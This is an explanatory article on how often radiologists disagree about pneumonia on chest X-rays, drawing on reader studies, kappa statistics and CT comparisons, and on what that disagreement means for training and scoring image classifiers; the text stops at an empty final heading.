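# Expert disagreement on chest X-rays: pneumonia labels from several readers and what they mean for supervised learning

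## What a pneumonia label on a chest X-ray is

Pneumonia is an infection of the lung tissue, and the chest X-ray is the most common way for doctors to confirm it. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images, reads the X-ray and records what it shows. Developers train image-reading software on large collections of X-rays, each with a label such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and then test the software against more labels of the same kind. Two radiologists often disagree about whether the same X-ray shows pneumonia, and when they do, somebody has to decide what its label will be, or whether a single label is enough.

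### From opacity to pneumonia

An X-ray machine sends a beam through the chest to a detector. The air in healthy lungs absorbs little of the beam, so they appear dark, while bone, muscle and fluid absorb more and appear lighter. An opacity is an area lighter than its surroundings. Because the image is flat, the ribs, heart, blood vessels and lungs overlap in it and can obscure a faint opacity.

Radiologists take their vocabulary largely from the Fleischner Society, an international body for chest imaging. The *Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging* (Bankier et al., 2024) defines an opacity as any area of increased X-ray absorption, small or widespread, whatever the cause. Consolidation is a narrower term, meaning that fluid or some other material has replaced the air in the alveoli, the tiny sacs where the lung exchanges gas. The area whitens evenly on an X-ray, sometimes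 with dark branching lines where the airways still hold air. The term doesn't indicate a cause either, since pus, blood and the fluid that builds up in heart failure (edema) can all fill the sacs. Atelectasis, the partial or complete collapse of a lung or part of it, also whitens the image, but the affected part shrinks.

Many doctors also write "infiltrate", usually meaning much the same as opacity. Bankier and colleagues class the word as obsolete and advise against it. Thompson (2005), in *Studies critique radiologists' reports in chest x-ray, knee MRI*, described a survey of physicians by a researcher named Patterson, who found confusion over the term and concluded that it did not help the clinician. The term is still used in machine learning. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting the National Institutes of Health Chest Radiograph Dataset with Expert Annotations*, started from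 a public collection whose labels included "infiltration", "consolidation" and "pneumonia", although one X-ray could reasonably have all three labels.

Pneumonia, by contrast, is the name of a disease. Shih and colleagues point out that pneumonia and edema can look alike on an image, and that a doctor needs clinical information and laboratory values to tell them apart. The word is also used inconsistently. Bankier and colleagues reserve "pneumonia" for infection and "pneumonitis" for lung inflammation of any cause, but acknowledge that people sometimes use the terms interchangeably. "Organizing pneumonia" is a repair process that can follow many kinds of lung injury.

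*Diagnosis and Management of Community-acquired Pneumonia* (2025), the American Thoracic Society's guideline for adults who fall ill outside hospital, defines the standard diagnosis as clinical signs and symptoms plus an image showing inflammation in the alveoli. Cough and fever alone cannot distinguish pneumonia from other chest infections. The guideline panel does not ask doctors to identify the microbe, because the tests miss too many cases, and it accepts that the diagnosis "carries substantial uncertainty". X-rays are also less accurate than computed tomography (CT), which shows the chest in cross-section. No routine test therefore confirms pneumonia the way a biopsy can confirm cancer.

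A fuller list of criteria shows how little of the diagnosis comes from the image. *The predictive value of the Systemic Inflammatory Response Index* (2026), a study of elderly patients with influenza, reproduces the list from a Chinese guideline for adults. The illness must begin outside hospital, and imaging must show a new change such as patchy infiltrates or consolidation. The patient must also have a new cough or worsening respiratory symptoms, fever, abnormal chest signs on examination, or a white blood cell count above 10 or below 4 billion per litre. The doctor must then exclude tuberculosis, lung cancer, edema, atelectasis, a clot in the lung's arteries and several other conditions. A single X-ray directly addresses only the imaging criterion among the positive criteria, and only in part, since a reader needs an earlier image to know that a change is new.

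### Two sources of labels

An image-derived label comes from a reader who looks at the X-ray, usually without the patient's history. Shih and colleagues collected such labels for a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) competition. Their readers had no clinical information, side views or earlier X-rays, so they were asked to judge how likely an opacity was to be pneumonia "in a patient with cough and fever". A positive label in that dataset is therefore a judgement about a hypothetical patient with those symptoms, and the real patient may have had neither.

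A report-derived label is extracted, usually by software, from the report a radiologist wrote in routine care, typically with some knowledge of why the patient had the X-ray. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) presents such software, built for 224,316 X-rays from Stanford Hospital. The software searches the closing summary of each report for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled, then applies rules to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. For example, "cannot exclude" makes a mention uncertain. The label is positive if any mention is positive, and uncertain if no mention is positive but at least one is uncertain.

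Irvin and colleagues kept pneumonia among their 14 labels "despite being a clinical diagnosis", to mark images that suggested infection as the main explanation. Their training set has 4,576 positive and 15,658 uncertain labels for pneumonia, compared with 92,669 positive and 4,341 uncertain labels for lung opacity. Radiologists at Stanford were evidently far more willing to commit to the visible finding than to the disease. Some of the hedging may be defensive. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* (2023) describes radiologists who use vague wording or long lists of possible diagnoses to avoid mistakes and disputes. An "uncertain" label can thus reflect the image, the reader's caution or local habits of phrasing.

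Labels from the X-ray and labels from its report can disagree about the same patient because they draw on different information. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) had radiologists label 650 X-rays from Cambridge without the reports, and separately label the reports without the X-rays. Of 148 patients whose reports mentioned consolidation, 93 had no positive label for it from the image. For atelectasis, 123 of the 165 positives on the image had no positive label from the report. Fytas and colleagues decline to rank one source above the other. In their account, an image-derived label reflects what a reader can recover from the X-ray alone, while a report-derived label reflects an interpretation that is informed by the patient's circumstances and meant to guide care. Labels also often differ between the report's description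 of findings and its closing summary. Neither the image-derived nor the report-derived label establishes that the patient had an infection.

### How developers train and score a classifier

A classifier takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each finding, which developers treat as a probability. During training, a computer runs through the labelled images in small batches (Irvin and colleagues used 16 at a time) and calculates a loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the label. The usual choice is cross-entropy. For a label *y*, which is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent, and an output *p*,

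loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

With a label of 1, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The training algorithm then adjusts the classifier's internal settings slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this through the whole collection, usually several times. It never checks a label against the patient, so a doubtful 1 pushes the output up as strongly as a certain one.

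Developers score the classifier on images it did not see in training. Each image has a reference label, which the developers treat as the correct answer. They pick a threshold, say 0.5, and count any output above it as a positive call. The table below shows results for one imaginary classifier on two sets of 1,000 images, one with 100 positive reference labels and the other with 500.

| Measure | What it counts | 100 positive | 500 positive |
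|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of positive images that the classifier flags | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | Share of negative images that it leaves alone | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | Share of flagged images that are positive | 47% | 89% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity) | 0.59 | 0.84 |

The classifier separates positive from negative images equally well in both columns. Precision and F1 are lower in the first column because its 900 negative images produce 90 false positives, compared with 80 true positives. An F1 score therefore means little without the proportion of positive images, which can change when someone relabels them.

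A lower threshold catches more true cases and raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Fytas and colleagues preferred AUC to F1 because their label sources differed in how many images they labeled positive. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a classifier can have a high AUC and still output very inaccurate probabilities.

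A radiologist who answers yes or no has one sensitivity and one false-alarm rate, and so appears as a point on the plot that shows a model's curve. Irvin and colleagues compared their model with three radiologists on 500 studies, using the consensus of five other radiologists as the reference. For an enlarged heart, edema and fluid around the lungs, the model's curve ran above all three points. Strictly, this shows only that the model agreed with the five radiologists' consensus more closely than the other three did. The comparison covered five findings, which did not include pneumonia.

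### Slips, borderline appearances and differing definitions

When one reader calls an X-ray positive for pneumonia and another calls it negative, one of them may have slipped, for example by missing a visible opacity behind a rib or clicking the wrong box. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, attributes 60–80% of radiologists' errors to failures of perception, where the reader misses something that is plain in retrospect. Most of the rest are misjudgements of something the reader did see. Readers will usually admit a slip when a colleague points it out.

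Readers can disagree without either having made a mistake, because some appearances are borderline. A faint haze at the base of a lung may be early infection, slight collapse or a shallow breath, and the image does not contain enough information to decide. The same reader may then answer differently on another day. Brady cites a study in which three experienced radiologists reread 60 abdominal CT scans. They had major disagreements with their own earlier reports on 32% of the scans and with other people's reports on 26%. These were not chest X-rays, and some of the reversals were no doubt mistakes, but the figures make it hard to attribute disagreement to a few weak readers.

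Readers may also see the same thing but apply different rules to it. In the Cambridge study, the radiologist who settled disagreements noted that, without a clinical history, some readers chose the broad label "lung opacity" where others chose "consolidation" or "edema". The rules for diagnosing pneumonia also vary. *Pneumonia* (2025), a review of diagnosis and treatment, summarises the 2019 American criteria as an infiltrate on imaging, one respiratory symptom and one further finding, such as fever or a raised white cell count. A patient with a new opacity and a cough, but no fever, a normal blood count and a clear chest on examination, would meet the Chinese criteria above but not the American ones. Criteria vary even more for patients on ventilators. *Unravelling the complexity of ventilator-associated pneumonia* (2024) counts 38 combinations of diagnostic criteria across 61 clinical studies.

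Two readers who define pneumonia the same way can still use different thresholds for calling it. One who worries about missing an infection may call pneumonia at 20% suspicion, while another who worries about unnecessary antibiotics may wait until 60%. They may disagree regularly even though they are equally skilled, because they are at different points on the same ROC curve.

Of these, only the slip is an error in the ordinary sense. Brady observes that "error" implies no room for disagreement about what is correct, and prefers "discrepancy" for reasonable differences between conscientious practitioners. *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* (2026) defines a discrepancy as a disagreement between readings and an error as a reading that a reference standard shows to be wrong. Pneumonia on an X-ray often has no good reference standard. A split vote also looks the same whatever caused it.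 Extra readings will usually outvote a slip, but they don't resolve disagreement between readers who use different definitions, and on a borderline image they may only confirm that opinion is divided.

### Kappa

Readers who say "no" to most images will agree on most of them by luck. Kappa corrects for this. With *p*ₒ as the observed agreement and *p*ₑ as the agreement to expect from chance,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

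Suppose two readers each call 10 of 100 images positive, with 5 in common. Each reader then has 5 positives that the other doesn't, and both call the remaining 85 images negative. Raw agreement is (5 + 85) / 100 = 90%. If the readers had chosen their positives at random, they would both say "yes" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of images and both say "no" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

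Rare findings lower kappa because they push chance agreement up and leave less room above it. In each row here the readers differ on 10 of the 100 images:

| Positives per reader | Shared positives | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 5 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 6 | 1 | 90% | 89% | 0.11 |

Part of the drop reflects real disagreement. In the bottom row, both readers flagged only one of the 11 images that either flagged, so one reader's positive call does little to predict the other's. But kappa also falls when the disease is rarer, even if the readers' skill stays the same. If two readers each catch 80% of true cases and correctly clear 90% of healthy patients, and their mistakes are independent, their kappa is 0.49 when half the patients have the disease and 0.31 when a tenth do. Kappas from an intensive care unit and a screening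 programme are therefore not directly comparable.

When readers may also answer "uncertain", researchers often measure agreement with a weighted kappa. Fytas and colleagues chose quadratic weights, which penalize a disagreement between positive and negative four times as heavily as one between uncertain and either of the other two labels.

Kappa also doesn't show the direction of a disagreement, which is visible only in the underlying counts. If one reader calls 10 of 100 images positive and the other calls those same 10 and another 10 positive, raw agreement is again 90%, chance agreement is 74% and kappa is 0.62. The second reader said "yes" on all 10 disputed images, as you would expect if that reader had a lower threshold. In the worked example, each reader said "yes" on half of the disputed images.

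## Reader studies: how often radiologists agree on pneumonia

The simplest way to measure disagreement among radiologists is to give several of them the same X-rays and compare their answers. Researchers have done this for decades, often with only a few readers and a few hundred images, and the results depend heavily on the question. Kappa is usually 0.5 to 0.7 when readers are asked whether a dense white area fills part of a lung, but it can fall below 0.2 for faint or patchy shadows. In the largest study, kappa for "pneumonia" itself was 0.30.

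### Early studies of adults and children

In the 1990s, two radiologists at a university hospital reread the X-rays of 282 adults with symptoms of pneumonia. A local radiologist had already reported an infiltrate in every patient. The two agreed that there was an infiltrate in 79.4% of patients and that there was none in 6.0%. That is 85% agreement, but kappa was only 0.37. Because both reported an infiltrate in nearly every patient, chance alone would produce about 77% agreement. They also judged whether each infiltrate was alveolar (in the air sacs) or interstitial (in the tissue between them). Both chose "alveolar" for 96% of the patients in whom they agreed on an infiltrate, but kappa was −0.01. The sample had almost no interstitial cases, so these results cannot show whether the radiologists were able to tell the two types apart.

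Outpatients pose the opposite problem, because most of them have clear lungs. In *Inter-observer variation in the interpretation of chest radiographs for pneumonia* (2004), radiologists at three local hospitals read the X-rays of 243 outpatients with chest infections, and a university radiologist reread them. The readings matched for 218 patients (89.7%), with a kappa of 0.53. Agreement was 94% on negative readings but only 59% on positive ones. These figures imply that both readers saw an infiltrate in about 18 patients and only one did in another 25. Kappa fell to 0.20 among patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which can itself change how the X-ray looks.

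In *Reliability of radiographic findings and the relation to etiologic agents* (2006), two radiologists and a respiratory physician reviewed 192 adults with pneumonia, and kappa for the main pattern of infiltrate was below 0.4. In *Disagreement in the interpretation of chest radiographs among specialists* (2006), a radiologist, a lung specialist, an infectious disease specialist and an internist reached low to moderate agreement on suspected pneumonia in adults. Their disagreements had no measurable effect on patient outcomes.

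In *Variability in the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs for the Diagnosis of Pneumonia*, Neuman, Lee and colleagues (2012) had six paediatric radiologists at two American hospitals read frontal and side views of 100 children. The radiologists knew that a doctor had suspected pneumonia but had no other clinical details. The researchers selected 50 children whose original reports raised no suspicion of pneumonia, 25 whose reports suggested an alveolar infiltrate and 25 whose reports suggested an interstitial one. Kappa was 0.69 for an alveolar infiltrate, 0.14 for an interstitial one and 0.47 for an infiltrate of any kind. All six radiologists gave the same answer about alveolar infiltrates for 72 children, but about infiltrates of any kind for only 35. A label that covers both kinds therefore mixes a fairly reliable judgement with a very unreliable one.

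### The World Health Organization reading standard

A vaccine against the bacteria that cause pneumonia should reduce the number of children whose X-rays show it, but researchers can't compare vaccine trials if each hospital defines pneumonia on X-rays differently. The World Health Organization (WHO) set up a working group to agree on definitions, and *Standardized interpretation of paediatric chest radiographs for the diagnosis of pneumonia* (Cherian, Mulholland and colleagues, 2005) describes the result.

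A reader first grades the image as adequate, suboptimal or uninterpretable, and then looks for three findings. Consolidation is a dense or fluffy opacity that occupies part or all of a lobe, or the entire lung. Pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the side of the chest wall. "Other infiltrate" covers lacy or patchy shadows, thickening around the airways and small areas of collapse. Consolidation counts as "primary endpoint pneumonia", and so does an effusion if it lies next to an infiltrate or is large enough to hide one. Other infiltrate alone does not count. The working group accepted that this rule would miss some cases because they wanted few false positives, and earlier studies had shown reasonable agreement on consolidation but considerable disagreement on other findings.

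Cherian and colleagues tested the standard with 20 radiologists and clinicians, who read 222 X-rays from children in Israel and South Africa. The reference was the majority reading, and a panel of four doctors settled disputed images. Of the 208 images that the panel considered interpretable, 43% were endpoint pneumonia by the reference, while individual readers found it in anywhere from 8% to 61%. Thirteen of the 20 had a kappa above 0.6 against the reference, but these kappas are somewhat inflated because every reader's own vote helped set the reference. At two hospitals both readers missed many of the reference positives, and at a third all three readers called too many images positive, so some of the variation probably came from local habits.

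In *Reliability and validity of the World Health Organization reading standards*, Ominde, Sande and colleagues (2018) applied the standard to chest X-rays from 2,716 children admitted with severe pneumonia to the county hospital in Kilifi, Kenya. A medical officer and a consultant radiologist read every image independently, after taking a short training course with three radiologists from Oxford. The Oxford radiologists later settled the disputed images. The two readers agreed about endpoint pneumonia on 89% of images, with a kappa of 0.68. Kappa was 0.61 for consolidation but only 0.19 for other infiltrate, even though the readers agreed about other infiltrate on 84% of images.

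*Accuracy of the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs* (Elemraid, Muller and colleagues, 2014) compared the routine reports on 169 children in northern England with a second reading by one senior radiologist who had not seen those reports. Each reading was classed as lobar, patchy, perihilar (around the roots of the lungs) or normal. The two readings differed for 37 children (22%), and kappa was 0.70. The second radiologist agreed with 47 of the 48 first reports that described lobar changes, but with only 22 of the 43 that described patchy changes. In 17 of the 37 disagreements, both readers saw something abnormal and differed only about its type. In the other 20, about 12% of all the children, they disagreed about whether the lungs were normal.

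Agreement was lower in the Pneumonia Etiology Research for Child Health (PERCH) study, which had a larger and more varied group of readers. The researchers collected 4,172 X-rays from children under five hospitalised with severe pneumonia in seven African and Asian countries. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* describes the two reading panels. The first had fourteen radiologists and paediatricians from the study sites, two of whom, picked at random, read each image. If they disagreed, two members of a second panel of four experienced radiologists read it without knowing the earlier answers, and discussion settled any remaining disagreement.

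In *Standardized Interpretation of Chest Radiographs in Cases of Pediatric Pneumonia*, the first two readers agreed about consolidation on 78% of images (kappa 0.50). The arbitrators agreed on 84% (kappa 0.61), even though they were reading the images on which the first two had disagreed. Across all five possible conclusions (consolidation, other infiltrate, both, normal or uninterpretable), the first readers agreed on only 43.5% of images (kappa 0.25) and the arbitrators on 48.5% (kappa 0.32). Researchers have since trained models on these panels' readings, for example in *Using Machine Learning Methods Incorporating Individual Reader Annotations*.

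In *Chest radiograph reading panel performance in a Bangladesh pneumococcal vaccine effectiveness study*, eight physicians trained in the WHO method worked in randomly assigned pairs to read 9,723 images, some of them uninterpretable. They agreed about endpoint pneumonia on 79% of the interpretable images, but kappa was only 0.35. An adjusted kappa, which sets chance agreement at 50% however rare the finding is, was 0.57. The ordinary kappa in Kilifi was almost twice as high. Rarity doesn't explain this gap, because the readers classified similar shares of images as endpoint pneumonia, 21% in Bangladesh and 23% in Kilifi. One possible reason is that Kilifi had a single pair of readers who received regular feedback, while the readers in Bangladesh worked in changing pairs.

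Unlike the researchers in the studies above, Bada, Carreazo and colleagues (2007), in *Inter-observer agreement in interpreting chest X-rays on children*, deliberately gave their readers no common definition. Three paediatric residents in Lima read 200 X-rays of wheezing children under two, knowing only that each child had a respiratory infection. The overall kappa was 0.2, and for alveolar infiltrate it ranged from 0.15 to 0.31 between pairs of readers. The residents reported alveolar infiltrates in similar numbers of children (107, 97 and 97) but often in different children, so different thresholds alone don't explain the disagreement. Comparing these results with Kilifi's can't isolate the effect of the WHO standard, because the Lima readers were doctors in training and Bada and colleagues had excluded lobar pneumonia, the easiest kind to recognise.

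### CheXthought: readings spoken aloud

For *CheXthought* (2026), Sharma, Long and colleagues recruited 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries to read 50,312 X-rays from the Stanford collection behind CheXpert. Each reader explained their reasoning aloud while tracing the relevant parts of the image with a cursor. Speech-recognition software transcribed the explanation, and the reader corrected the transcript. The researchers extracted the findings from the text and mapped them to the 14 CheXpert labels. They counted a finding as present only if the reader explicitly identified it as present in the transcript.

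The agreement analysis covers 22,712 images with 47,297 readings. Images had just over two readers on average, and some had as many as 36. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two readers. They also checked how often a reading included a finding recorded in the original hospital report, and how often readers hedged with phrases such as "likely" or "cannot exclude".

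| Finding | Kappa between readers | Share of the report's positives that readers also found | Readings with hedged wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.92 | 55% | 48% |
| Pleural effusion | 0.90 | 83% | 74% |
| Edema | 0.71 | 65% | 75% |
| Consolidation | 0.61 | 42% | 75% |
| Lung opacity | 0.44 | 71% | 75% |
| Pneumonia | 0.30 | 37% | 78% |

Consolidation has the same kappa here as it did in Kilifi. The kappa for pneumonia is far lower, at 0.30, probably partly because readers describe the same finding in different words. If one reader says "right lower lobe consolidation" and another says "right lower lobe pneumonia", they may have seen the same thing, but they disagree on the pneumonia label because leaving the word out counts as a "no". The mapping also turned every "infiltrate" into a lung opacity, whatever the reader meant by it. The pneumonia kappa therefore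 measures agreement about when to use the word as well as agreement about the image.

Sharma and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement in their data to ambiguous labels. They note that fractures were rare but reached a kappa of 0.70. A rare finding can therefore have a high kappa, but rarity may still have lowered the kappa for pneumonia.

Access to the original report may also have raised agreement. Readers could see it after about two minutes, and three-quarters of the readings took at least two and a half minutes. Readers who consulted the report would have moved towards the same answer, but they didn't just copy it, since they mentioned pneumonia in only 37% of the cases where the report had recorded it.

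Across all findings, 61% of readings contained hedged wording, so the 78% for pneumonia is high but not exceptional. Sharma and colleagues then trained a model to predict from the image how much readers will disagree.

### REVEAL-CXR: readers who check suggested labels

REVEAL-CXR is a smaller collection that the RSNA released in January 2026 to test AI models. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was made. Language models first extracted findings from hospital reports and mapped them to 12 labels. These did not include pneumonia, and the closest was airspace opacity. Seventeen chest radiologists from 10 institutions then reviewed 1,000 X-rays, with three readers per image. They saw the suggested labels but not the report, answered "agree all", "agree mostly" or "disagree", and could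 add a comment. For 681 images, the researchers had enough information to list the findings that at least two of the three readers supported.

Kappa between each radiologist and the majority list was 0.48 for airspace opacity and between 0.74 and 0.81 for most other findings. Two features of the design push these figures up. All three readers started from the same suggestions, which may have made their answers more alike, although at least two of them rejected or amended the suggested list on 62% of the images. Each reader's own vote also counted towards the majority, which has a large effect with only three readers. If three people tossed coins, each would match the majority 75% of the time, because the third person's toss decides the result whenever the other two split. With chance agreement at 50%, their kappa would be 0.50. The radiologists were not guessing at random, but their 0.48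 probably reflects weaker agreement than a kappa of 0.48 between two independent readers. The gap between airspace opacity and the other findings is more informative, since the same inflation affects them all.

### What moves agreement

Training raises agreement, at least at the start. In *A chest radiograph scoring system in patients with severe acute respiratory infection*, pairs of radiologists scoring the same X-rays reached weighted kappas of 0.75 and 0.83. Medical students agreed less with the radiologists, with kappas of 0.53 and 0.56, and a research nurse reached 0.49. In CheXthought, kappa across all 14 findings rose from 0.68 for residents in their second postgraduate year to 0.79 for fully qualified radiologists. Further experience may add little outside radiology. *Pediatric chest radiograph interpretation in a real-life setting* compares emergency paediatricians with radiologists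 on 1,373 X-rays, and kappa was 0.50 for residents and 0.51 for board-certified paediatricians. It was 0.39 on X-rays taken after midnight, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

Experienced readers can agree less than novices because they are more willing to commit to a specific diagnosis. Li, Pehrson and colleagues (2022), in *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, asked six readers to label chest X-rays from a list that included both "infiltrate" and the more specific "infection". One novice never used "infection" and the other used it twice, while the two experienced readers used it 30 and 13 times. The experienced pair's positive agreement on it was 0.14, which implies that they chose the same image only about three times. The novices' overall agreement on infection was much higher because they almost never reported it. Singh, Curtis and colleagues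 (2011), in *Junior doctors' interpretation of CXRs is more consistent than consultants*, found a similar pattern for possible pneumonia. High agreement among beginners may only mean that they all avoid the difficult label.

The evidence on clinical history is more limited. CheXthought readers referred to the patient's history in 55% of the readings where it was available. Those readings matched the original report somewhat more often, mainly for pneumothorax, where the request for the X-ray often names the problem. There was no significant difference for pneumonia. When Sharma and colleagues compared readers of the same image, those who mentioned the history matched the report only 1.4 percentage points more often. History can also increase agreement without helping readers see more in the image. If they all know that a patient has a cough and fever, they may all lean towards pneumonia when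 the image is unclear.

Poor images make readers less certain. CheXthought readers hedged in 84% of readings of suboptimal images, compared with 44% for optimal ones. But readers also disagree about image quality. In Kilifi, the two readers' kappa for quality was 0.15, and in Bangladesh the kappa for whether an image could be interpreted at all was 0.25. Andronikou, Lambert and colleagues (2017) note in *Guidelines for the use of chest radiographs in community-acquired pneumonia* that overlapping soft tissue can mask up to 40% of the lung on a single frontal view, even when the image is technically good.

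A written standard seems to help most with findings that are already fairly clear. In an American study, Neuman and colleagues gave radiologists the WHO descriptions on a form, with no training, and kappa for alveolar infiltrate was 0.69. The trained readers in Kilifi reached 0.68 for endpoint pneumonia. Kappa was below 0.2 for interstitial infiltrate in the American study and for other infiltrate in Kilifi. Andronikou and colleagues attribute some of this disagreement to the word "infiltrate", which the WHO kept in its standard. Agreement in Kilifi did not clearly improve over the study, even though the arbitrators gave the primary readers feedback after every batch of about 100 images.

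To measure how often readers contradict themselves, the Kilifi researchers slipped 159 repeat images into later batches. Kappa between the first and second readings of endpoint pneumonia was 0.63 for one reader and 0.78 for the other, much like the 0.68 between the two readers. For other infiltrate, the first reader's kappa with their own earlier answers was 0.11. In the original WHO test, 19 of the 20 readers had a kappa above 0.6 with their own readings from 8 to 30 days earlier. (Ominde and colleagues quote this figure as agreement with the reference reading, but only 13 readers passed that mark.)

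Some of the most consistent readers in the WHO test agreed poorly with the reference, which suggests that they applied a stable threshold different from everyone else's. More training might shift that threshold, but it probably wouldn't make readers more consistent if they contradict their own earlier answers on faint shadows.

### Agreement and accuracy

Neuman and colleagues warn that "reproducibility does not imply accuracy", since two readers can agree and both be wrong. In Kilifi, the Oxford panel checked 232 images on which the primary readers had agreed. The panel found endpoint pneumonia on 40 of them, and both primary readers had missed it on 13 of those. The panel members were also reading X-rays, so this comparison measures one group's judgement against another's.

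Disagreement sets a lower limit on error. If two readers give opposite answers about whether a child has consolidation, one of them must be wrong. The first PERCH readers disagreed about consolidation on 22% of images, so their average error rate was at least 11%. The agreement figures don't set an upper limit on that rate.

Researchers can also increase agreement in ways that make a label less accurate. The Kilifi readers ignored any consolidation smaller than a rib and the space next to it, a cut-off that Ominde and colleagues call arbitrary. Such a rule makes readers more consistent but misses smaller pneumonias. Elemraid and colleagues cite a reanalysis of a South African vaccine trial which suggested that the WHO definition could understate the vaccine's effect on pneumococcal pneumonia by up to 63%.

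Reader studies can't show how many true cases a definition misses, because all the readers see the same image. Neuman and colleagues thought only invasive tests such as a lung biopsy could establish whether an alveolar infiltrate indicates bacterial pneumonia.

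## Comparisons with CT: whether the agreed label matches the disease

If a patient has a CT scan soon after an X-ray, researchers can check whether readers who agree are right, because CT shows the same lungs in much more detail. In studies where every patient had both images, radiologists reading the X-rays missed about a quarter to more than half of the opacities that CT showed. They also reported many opacities that CT did not show.

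### Opacities that appear on only one of the two images

Self, Courtney and colleagues (2012), in *High Discordance of Chest X-ray and CT for Detection of Pulmonary Opacities*, matched the first X-ray and first CT scan of 3,423 adults at 12 American emergency departments. Nearly all had breathlessness, chest pain or a cough, and their doctors were checking for a blood clot in the lung. Research assistants went through the radiologists' routine reports and recorded an opacity whenever a report mentioned an opacity, infiltrate, consolidation or pneumonia. The published percentages imply these counts:

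| | Opacity on CT | No opacity on CT |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity on X-ray | 83 | 226 |
| No opacity on X-ray | 108 | 3,006 |

On X-ray, radiologists missed 108 of the 191 opacities seen on CT (57%), and 226 of the 309 opacities they did report (73%) were absent on CT. X-ray and CT agreed for 90% of patients, but kappa was only 0.28. Self and colleagues attribute the misses to opacities too small to see on X-ray and to regions it shows poorly, such as the lung bases. They are less sure why so many X-ray opacities were absent on CT, but suggest temporary lung collapse, shallow breaths and poor positioning.

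The 73% depends heavily on who was in the study, because only 5.6% of the patients had an opacity on CT. If half had one and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, only about 14% of the X-ray opacities would be absent on CT.

Patients with suspected pneumonia are a better test. In the PACSCAN study, doctors at four Paris hospitals enrolled 319 such adults and gave each a CT scan within four hours. X-rays showed an infiltrate in 188 patients, and CT ruled out pneumonia in 56 of them (30%). CT also revealed an infiltrate in 40 patients whose X-rays had shown none, roughly a third of that group. The emergency physicians rated the likelihood of pneumonia before and after the scan, and changed their rating for 59% of patients. They excluded pneumonia in 4 patients before CT and in 92 afterwards, including 11 of the 143 they had first called definite cases. Because of the scan, they started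 antibiotics in 51 patients and stopped them in 29.

Lorentzen (2025), in *Empiric Antibiotic Treatment and Diagnostic Imaging for Pneumonia*, reports similar figures for 325 Danish emergency patients with suspected pneumonia. X-ray had a sensitivity and specificity of 69% each against standard CT.

The miss rate looks much lower when doctors choose whom to scan. Applied Radiology's *Ultrasound for pneumonia?* describes 2,251 Americans in hospital with pneumonia, of whom 97% had visible signs on X-ray and 3% had signs only on CT. A BestBETs summary, *Chest XRay versus Chest CT for Diagnosis of Pneumonia*, covers 428 admitted patients, of whom 11% were diagnosed by CT after a negative or unclear X-ray. Both groups included only patients already diagnosed with pneumonia. Someone with pneumonia, a clear X-ray and no CT scan would probably not have been in either group, so these figures understate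 how often X-rays miss pneumonia.

Researchers also have to decide how to treat hedged reports. Makhnevich and colleagues found that X-ray's sensitivity and specificity fell as the reports contained more uncertain language, according to AuntMinnie's *Uncertain findings sabotage x-ray's value for pneumonia*. Hedging in CT reports had a smaller effect. Most earlier studies excluded uncertain findings, so they may have overstated X-ray's accuracy.

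### Why a vote cannot repair a shared blind spot

A second reader does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Utility of chest CT after a chest X-ray*, two radiologists read the X-rays and CT scans of 500 emergency patients without knowing their histories, and agreed on an answer for each. They missed pneumonic infiltrates on X-ray in 55% of 205 patients.

A majority vote corrects an error only if most of the readers avoid it. Suppose three readers are each right on 80% of images and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

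0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

If all three readers instead fail on the same 20% of images, every vote is unanimous and the majority is right 80% of the time, no better than one reader. In an intermediate case, half of each reader's errors fall on images that everyone gets wrong, and the other half are independent.

| Errors shared by all readers | Two readers agree | Majority of three is right | Limit with ever more readers |
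|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 89.6% | 100% |
| Half | 82% | 86.9% | 90% |
| All | 100% | 80% | 80% |

All the readers in the table are equally accurate, but their agreement ranges from 68% to 100%. Majority voting corrects the fewest errors when agreement is highest, so the majority labels in the bottom row contain the most errors. A dataset builder who saw only the votes would still trust that row most, because its readers agree most often.

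Majority voting can make a label worse. If only 30% of readers would report a faint opacity, a majority of three will report it 22% of the time, because a reader who is alone in seeing it is outvoted.

Self and colleagues had one reader per image, so we cannot tell from their data which misses another radiologist would have caught. Kristjánsdóttir, Taekker and colleagues (2022), in *Ultra-low dose computed tomography of the chest in an emergency setting*, had several people read each image. Three radiologists, three senior clinicians, three junior clinicians and three medical students read X-rays and ultra-low-dose CT scans from 91 patients, with a chest radiologist's reading of a separate CT as the reference. For pneumonia, the radiologists agreed more with one another and with the reference when they read the ultra-low-dose scans, so the X-ray itself was probably limiting both their agreement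 and their accuracy. The other groups did not improve on pneumonia.

### A neural network scored against an expert panel

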